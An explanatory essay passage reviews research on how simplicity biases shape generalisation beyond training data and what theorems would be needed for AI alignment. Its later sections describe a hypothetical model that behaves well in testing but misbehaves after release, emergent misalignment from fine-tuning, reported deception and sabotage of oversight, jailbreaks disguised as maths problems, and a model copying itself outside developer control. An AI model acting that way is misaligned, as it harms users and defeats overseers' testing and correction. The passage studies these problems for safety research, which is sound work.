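Sparsity and maximum margin both assign each rule a complexity R, and the learner chooses the rule with the lowest R among those that fit the training data. For sparsity, R is the number of features the rule uses. For maximum margin in a linear model, R is the squared length of the weights, and a rule fits if every training example gets a score of at least 1. R can also be another measure, such as the degree of a polynomial, and rules that are simplest by different measures can behave very differently outside the training data.

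### Assuming that the truth is simplest

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, study this scheme for models with a list of parameters β. Many values of β may fit the training distribution D equally well. Their central assumption is that the true parameters β* have the lowest R of all of these. R must be smooth and convex, which allows the squared length of the weights but not a count of features. The learner minimises

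training loss + λR(β).

Suppose that every other model that fits D has an R at least Δ higher than R(β\*). With n examples, the training loss of any model differs from its true average by at most about √(log n/n), up to a constant. Ge and colleagues choose λ so that λΔ is several times larger than this. The penalty for the extra complexity then outweighs any advantage that a wrong model could gain by chance, so the learner ends up near β\*. The remaining excess loss on D′ is at most of the order of

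(T + S/Δ²) · log n/n.

T measures how poorly the training inputs determine the parameters that matter on D′, and it equals the number of parameters if D′ equals D. D and D′ need not overlap. S depends on how steeply R changes at β*. Doubling the data roughly halves the bound. Halving Δ quadruples the second term.

A second theorem is meant for a vanishing gap, where the models that fit form a continuous family and some are almost as simple as β\*. It assumes that any model that fits and has R within Δ of the minimum lies within a distance Δ^τ of β\*, with τ at least 9. The bound then shrinks like n^−(1 − 2/(3τ)), or about n^−0.93 for τ = 9.

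As stated, however, this condition seems impossible to meet. Suppose R is the squared length and the models that fit are (1, s) for all small s, so β\* is (1, 0). The model (1, 0.1) has an R 0.01 above the minimum, so the condition requires it to lie within 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸, of β\*, but it is 0.1 away. The same conflict arises for any smooth R, because a short step changes R by at most a constant times the step's length.

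The first theorem doesn't cover such families either, since it assumes that the models that fit the data are isolated points. Even the linear model with a red pixel coded as 1 violates this assumption, because only the sum of the pixel's weight and the intercept affects the fit. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units changes β but not the predictions or the squared length, so Δ is zero. Ge and colleagues suggest treating equivalent models as one, but leave the proof to future work.

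The explanation also depends mostly on the assumption about β*. If x XOR y were simpler than x by the chosen measure, the same argument would imply that the learner converges to x XOR y. By Goodman's argument, which of the two is simpler depends on the language used to describe them.

Ge and colleagues base the assumption on experiments. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on 200,000 pictures of circles that varied in background (light or dark), colour (blue or red) and size (large or small). With each attribute coded as 0 or 1, the training pictures covered only the combinations 000, 001, 010 and 100. The model still generated accurate pictures of the other four combinations.

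They then trained a small network on the simpler task of returning its input, a list of three numbers close to one of the same four combinations. The network also correctly returned inputs near the other four. For comparison, they trained networks to give correct outputs near the first four combinations and wrong ones near the rest. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights. Part of this difference comes from the design of the comparison, because fitting extra examples can't reduce the smallest sum of squared weights a network needs.

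The task also favours simple rules. Any linear rule with an intercept that is right on the four training combinations is right on all eight, because the other four are combinations of these (for example, 011 = 010 + 001 − 000). A rule that fits the training combinations but fails on others needs an extra term, such as the product of the second and third attributes added to the first output. That product is zero throughout training because no training combination has more than one attribute equal to 1. Here the simplest rule is correct because the attributes don't interact.

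### The lowest-degree polynomial

When every input is 1 or −1, any function can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs. The majority vote of three people is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 3 because its largest product contains three inputs. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained models on every input except those in a withheld region, then examined their outputs there. Several architectures came close to the *minimum-degree* rule. This rule is the function with the least weight on the highest-degree products among all those that fit the training data, with ties settled by the next degree down.

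In one experiment, the inputs had 15 bits and the label was the product of the first two. The training set left out all inputs where both of those bits were −1. The lowest-degree rule that fits the training data is x₀ + x₁ − 1.

| x₀ | x₁ | Correct label, x₀x₁ | Lowest-degree rule, x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never seen) | 1 | −3 |

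A transformer trained on these data learned almost exactly the rule in the last column, so its output for the unseen case had the wrong sign. Sparsity could not have predicted this, because each rule uses two features. In another experiment, the correct function always gave the same output when the input bits were shifted round in a circle, but the lowest-degree rule did not. The transformer again learned a rule close to the lowest-degree one.

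In the pixel example, the lowest-degree rule is the right one, because the animal a has degree 1 and the XOR rule ap, the product of animal and pixel, has degree 2. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that the lowest-degree rule never uses features that are fixed at 1 throughout training. The rule therefore fails whenever the correct label depends on one of those features.

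Abbe and colleagues prove that a preference for products of few inputs follows from small weights in a *random features model*, a network whose first layer is random and fixed. With d inputs, the first-layer weights have a size of about 1/√d, so a product of k inputs contributes only weakly to each neuron's output. To produce that product at full strength, the second layer's weights need a squared length at least of the order of d^k. With 100 inputs, that is about 100 for a single input and about 10,000 for a product of two. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest second-layer weights that fit, so it avoids products of many inputs. The theorem requires a label that depends on a fixed number of inputs while d grows, and a suitable activation function. With the activation z², for example, single inputs and pairs require about the same squared length.

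Depth can also help a network ignore an input that never varied. A linear model trained from zero gave the red pixel and the intercept equal weights of −½. Abbe and colleagues study linear networks with at least two layers, in which each input passes through its own chain of weights. If the initial weights are small enough, the intercept ends up supplying almost the whole constant, and the frozen input gets almost no weight. This happens because the intercept starts growing immediately, while the updates to the other weights are at first as small as the weights themselves.

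The preference for low degree may also explain why networks have trouble extending parity to longer strings. In one version of that task, the label is the product of all the bits, and training includes only strings with at most r bits equal to −1. Some function of degree at most r then fits the training data. Abbe and colleagues' theorem implies that the lowest-degree rule has a squared test error above a million for 15 bits and r = 10, although every label is 1 or −1.

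The preference for low-degree rules is weaker in some ordinary multi-layer networks and at very large learning rates. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) found that it can also disappear when inputs take more than two values. In the paper's example, the label is always 1, the first input is 1 throughout training, and each of the other inputs takes at least three values. The lowest-degree rule is the constant 1, but a random features model with activation (1 + z)² converges to 0.4x₁ + 0.6 as the number of inputs grows. If x₁ changes to −1, the output falls to 0.2. Transformers also sometimes learned higher-degree rules when the inputs were whole numbers. For random features models, the preference returns if the first-layer weights are made vanishingly small or the inputs are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex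 plane.

### Straight lines and constants

When inputs can grow without limit, the output of a ReLU network must eventually become linear along any ray from the origin, because the network is made of linear pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the range of the training data. Just outside that range, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the output along each ray. They also proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

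Such a network cannot follow most curves beyond its training data. Suppose it has learned x² between −1 and 1, and continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at x = 1, which is 2. At x = 10 it predicts 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, but the correct value is 100. If the true function is linear, the network learns it everywhere, given enough data and training inputs that cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one feature never varied in the training data or some features had only one sign. Xu and colleagues connect this with shortcuts, because training data in which camels appear only in deserts lacks some combinations of features.

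How a network extrapolates depends on its activation function. Networks with tanh units extrapolated tanh functions well, and two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratics. Four-layer quadratic networks failed because composing the units produces higher powers. Xu and colleagues conclude that extrapolating well on a non-linear task depends on building the right non-linearity into the architecture or the features. They tested this with graph neural networks on tasks such as finding shortest paths.

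Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a different pattern for images and text. Across eight data sets, the network's predictions moved closer to a constant as the test inputs became easier for a small classifier to distinguish from the training inputs. This constant was roughly the best prediction a model could make without using the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in the training data.

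This seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two numbers. The input (1, 0) gives a signal of 1, while (0.1, 0.99), which has almost the same length, gives 0.1. If the signal keeps shrinking over several layers, the constants built into the network determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues link this to the margin. In sufficiently deep and wide ReLU networks, widening the margin favours weight matrices that respond strongly to little more than one direction, so an internal representation with almost no component along that direction produces almost no output.

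The two patterns apply to different changes in the input. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers inputs that grow in a fixed direction, and a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output whenever the input doubles. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of bounded magnitude, and their experiments used changes such as noise, rotation and new artistic styles, which alter an image's direction more than its magnitude.

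Drifting towards a constant can be useful if the constant is a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the correct class out of ten, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class without looking at the picture gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is better. As the pictures became less familiar, these networks abstained more often, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. But the drift is not reliable protection, because Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including *adversarial* inputs, which someone has altered deliberately to mislead the network.

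### When simple features crowd out the others

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that the preference for simple rules causes many failures on new data. They measure a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In their main image experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck.

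Four kinds of deep network learned to classify the pictures perfectly, and all of them used only the digit. Replacing the digits at random reduced their accuracy to chance, while replacing the vehicles at random changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. They could have used the vehicles, since one of the networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Networks trained on artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones also used only the simple feature.

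These networks learned a sparse rule, but not one with a wide margin. In a data set with 50 features that each predict the label, a rule that combines them all has a margin about seven times (√50) as wide as a rule that uses one. Shah and colleagues also prove that training can make a network with one hidden layer rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one separates the classes by a wider margin. Their result describes the network after a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't contradict Lyu and Li's theorem.

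The preference can reduce accuracy even on D. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95 per cent of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95 per cent. Neither combining several networks nor training on adversarial inputs made them use the complex features.

The difference from Ge and colleagues' experiment is in the training data. In theirs, each attribute varied while the others stayed at 0, so the data were enough to determine what each one did, and a preference for simplicity was needed only to rule out interactions between them. Here, the digit and the vehicle always changed together, so the simplest rule could leave out one of them. If the label was meant to describe the vehicle, the network discarded the feature it needed. Teney, Abbasnejad and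 colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, expect this failure to become more common as tasks get harder, because a shortcut is then more likely to be simpler than the correct rule.

To remedy this, they train many classifiers at once and penalise them for relying on the same features. For each training example, they compute the gradient of each classifier's output, which shows how the output responds to small changes in each feature. The penalty is the sum of the dot products between these gradients. If two classifiers both use only the first of two features, their gradients might both be (1, 0), with a dot product of 1. If one switches to the second feature, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the penalty falls to zero.

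Teney and colleagues tested this on pictures made of four blocks, each of which predicted the label. Ordinary training, even with popular forms of regularisation, always produced classifiers that relied on the block showing a handwritten digit, and they did no better than chance when only another block was informative. The diversity penalty let classifiers learn from the blocks that ordinary training ignored. Someone must still choose among the resulting classifiers, and data from D cannot settle the choice because they may all do equally well on it. Teney and colleagues suggest using a small labelled sample from another distribution, or asking an expert to judge which features each classifier uses.

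Stopping training earlier may also help. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that, for data with an XOR-like pattern, the preference for a few simple directions becomes stronger late in training. Their proof assumes that a network with four neurons converges in a particular way, which they checked by experiment. They therefore expected features from the middle of training to transfer better to new tasks, and experiments with pictures that paired digits and photographs supported this. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues' result suggests training longer instead, because this widens the margin.

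## What would a theorem have to say to help with AI alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Aaronson argues that, from one angle, this is a problem of OOD generalisation. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful, harmless and honest. The question is whether it will act that way after release, on prompts unlike any in its training, or whether it gave those answers only because it recognised the test.

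This description doesn't fit some harms, such as when a model made the same mistake in training without anyone noticing, or when several systems cause harm together although each behaves safely on its own. But it fits the case that worries Aaronson most, and the theorem on sparse rules can express that case exactly.

### A marker for deployment

Suppose a model must either answer or refuse each request. Let b be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let z be 0 before the model's release and 1 afterwards. The ground truth f is to refuse exactly when b is 1. One request in 1,000 is harmful, both before and after release.

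| Rule | Features used | Error in testing | Error after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if harmful | b | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse if harmful, unless released | b and z | 0% | 0.1% (every harmful request) |

Aaronson and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers a rule if D and D′ agree on the features that the rule or f uses. For the first rule, the only such feature is b, so the guarantee holds after release. The second rule also uses z, and D and D′ have no value of z in common, so the theorem doesn't cover it. This is the same problem as in the pixel example, with the model's release in place of the yellow pixel.

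A learner limited to one feature would have to choose the first rule. But behaving well surely depends on many features. If it takes 1,000, the second rule takes 1,001, and nobody knows the right limit that precisely. The marker also may not make the second rule less sparse. Language models learn from ordinary text what tests and real use look like, so a model may represent whether it is being tested before anyone trains it to refuse harmful requests. It might have a single feature for "harmful request that testers will see", which equals b throughout testing and is always 0 after release. A rule that uses only this feature is as sparse as f.

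Maximum margin doesn't solve this problem either. As in the pixel example, it gives more weight to whichever of two matching features has the larger scale, which could be the one that is always 0 after release.

### Five requirements

To help with alignment, a theorem must cover the distributions that the model will really meet. It can't cover every change, as Yang and colleagues' impossibility results for domain generalisation show. Theorem 3 covers all suitable D′ at once, so D′ may even depend on which rule the model has learned. This matters for systems that take actions. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, the model's own actions affect what data it sees next. But those actions can also change the relevant features, and so can users. For example, if a model answers one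 request in 10,000 wrongly, a user who finds such a request and repeats it gets a wrong answer every time.

Someone must also be able to check the theorem's conditions before release. Nobody knows all the features that f uses, and z changes only after release. A more practical condition would be about the model itself, such as requiring that its answers stay the same when researchers alter its internal representation of z.

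Current methods can predict some effects of training, but not reliably. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. They measured how this changed the models' adherence to other values. If a model followed a second value in 60 per cent of test scenarios before training and 80 per cent afterwards, training had closed half the gap to 100 per cent, for a score of 0.5. They predicted these scores by comparing the original model's internal activity when it applied each value. The best comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured scores, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 may help developers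 choose training data, but it's far too weak to certify a model as safe.

Third, the theorem must identify which rule training selects. A guarantee for a whole class can't help if the class contains both rules in the table. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reports a proof that functions much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. A random search for weights that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these simpler functions. It is still unknown whether this preference extends to all short programs and what it implies for practical training methods.

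Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, to show how simplicity could work against alignment. The theory mostly concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Suppose U is a region of simple but misaligned solutions and V is a region of more complex, aligned ones. After n examples, ignoring smaller terms,

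log(P(U)/P(V)) = (c_V − c_U) · log n − (ℓ_U − ℓ_V) · n.

Here ℓ is the average training loss and c is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity that is lower when many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. If the misaligned solution's coefficient is 50 lower than the aligned solution's and its loss is 0.001 higher, the learner selects the misaligned solution until n reaches about 670,000. After that, it selects the aligned solution, because the lower loss outweighs the higher complexity.

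In the deployment example, however, both rules have the same loss, so the second term is zero and more data of the same kind never corrects a wrong preference. The two rules may also have the same coefficient. If z enters the network as a feature that is 0 throughout training, the weights applied to it have no effect on the training loss. Two networks that differ only in those weights have the same coefficient, and the choice between them depends on the initial weights. Gradient descent may also behave differently from Bayesian learning, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment with small transformers in which it approached a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one, as the theory suggests.

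Fourth, the theorem has to apply to features that the model computes. A language model receives tokens, and no single token means "harmful". The model must work out b from them, and it may fail when the wording changes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the open model gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to a set of plainly worded harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to 8.1 per cent of 313 such requests rewritten as maths problems. A theorem that took b as given would not cover this failure.

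Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, show how researchers might find the relevant features. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o in terms of 2.1 million directions, and found ten that strongly affect whether the model behaves badly. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in models that had developed it. These experiments show that the directions influence the output, but applying Theorem 3 would require the full set of features that the output depends on, which is much harder to establish.

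Finally, the theorem must control rare events. After release, the second rule in the table answers every harmful request, yet its error rate is only 0.1 per cent, so it would satisfy a guarantee with ε = 1 per cent. A smaller ε requires far more data. The earlier example of 3-sparse medical rules needed about 36,000 patients for ε = 5 per cent, and would need 4.4 billion for one error in a million. Even then, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could make 100 errors a day, and the bound would be the same whether those errors were trivial or catastrophic. A separate bound on the error rate for harmful requests would help by excluding the second rule, which gets all of them wrong.

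Direct testing has a similar problem. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures occur less than once in a million requests, testers need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials must come from D′.

All five requirements assume that somebody can define f. Aaronson, discussing a different approach to alignment, asks how to formalise "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that doing so may be most of the problem.

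### Which rule does training choose?

Some evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. At least two rules fit this training data: "behave badly when writing code" and "behave badly". The topic never varied in training, just as z never varies before release, and the model moved towards the rule that doesn't depend on topic.

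Wang and colleagues obtained the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and also with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

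This is what a preference for sparse rules would predict, since the general rule doesn't depend on the topic. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues which found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as judged by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the data well, and stable if disturbing the weights slightly does little harm to the fit. Efficiency is linked to maximum margin, which in a linear model also favours the smallest weights that fit.

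Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. None of the schedules produced a clearly better-behaved model with a similar or lower training loss. However, the model's internal activity on a question before this training partly predicted its later score, accounting for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation across questions.

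The same preference could help alignment by favouring "behave well" over "behave well unless released". Good behaviour seems to spread as easily as bad. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that good examples of almost any single kind restored good behaviour across a wide range of requests.

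But models don't always learn the most general rule. Askin and colleagues trained models on harmful answers that combined one of three topics (medicine, finance or sport) with one of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). The bad behaviour spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks, so the learned rule depended on the task. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. With natural, human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

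Alignment training can also produce a rule that depends on context. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a misaligned model on human feedback made it behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of principles. The resulting models gave harmful answers to at most 1.4 per cent of disguised requests, down from 8.1 per cent. Their rate of lying on factual questions also fell at first, but returned close to its original level after the final stage of training.

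One possible explanation is that further training starts from a model with existing behaviours. Training may then favour the smallest change that fits the new data, which need not produce the simplest rule overall. If the model already behaves badly as an agent, correcting only its chat behaviour may be a smaller change than correcting both. Theorems about learning from scratch don't cover this case. These experiments also can't fully test the deployment example, because every question in them is part of a test.

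### What to do without such a theorem

Aaronson wants more theory because progress in alignment has been almost entirely empirical, and he fears that methods with only empirical support will stop working when they matter most, for example against a superintelligence. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare alignment to steam engines, which engineers built by trial and error until accidents at higher temperatures and pressures made a theory of heat necessary for safety. Others argue that machine learning reached its present capabilities with almost no theory of generalisation, so alignment may not need one either. Which view is right depends largely on whether failures will be visible and small enough to correct, because developers can't fix a problem in testing if it appears only after release.

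Many alignment proposals train a model on questions whose answers people can check, then trust it on questions that nobody can check. Some researchers would rather not rely on unexplained generalisation, so they favour plans that remove this step, make it as small as possible or test it thoroughly. But some such step is hard to avoid. Neural networks often succeed on unfamiliar inputs, and a strict ban on assuming they will would rule out methods that work.

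Developers can also reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on the most concerning high-stakes decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model outside its developer's control, or whether to accept an argument that its real goal is something else, and varying the details and surroundings of each decision. In the deployment example, the training set would include realistic simulations of life after release, so that a rule that misbehaves there makes visible mistakes. This would not expose a model that can tell the simulation from real deployment. The post warns that the method could backfire if the training conflicts with the rest of what a capable model has learned about its goals, because the model might reason its way to a different conclusion. The method might also give developers false confidence.

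Unfamiliar inputs are inevitable, so another approach is to train the system to be cautious with them, by asking a person for help or choosing a safe default. There are guarantees for selective classifiers, which can decline to answer, but they require a sample of the unfamiliar inputs, which developers don't have before release. Waiting for a person to answer isn't always safe, and people can't answer every question from a very large number of systems. Caution is also more useful when built in during training than as a way to catch a model that is already misaligned, since such a model may not ask for help.

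Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for studying how training data shape a model's internal structure, because two models can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently. They want better methods for reading that structure, and a science of choosing data to produce the structure developers intend. Such work would bear directly on the third and fourth requirements. They answer critics who consider the task hopeless by pointing out that sparse autoencoders have already found a good deal of interpretable structure in large language models. But they accept that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.
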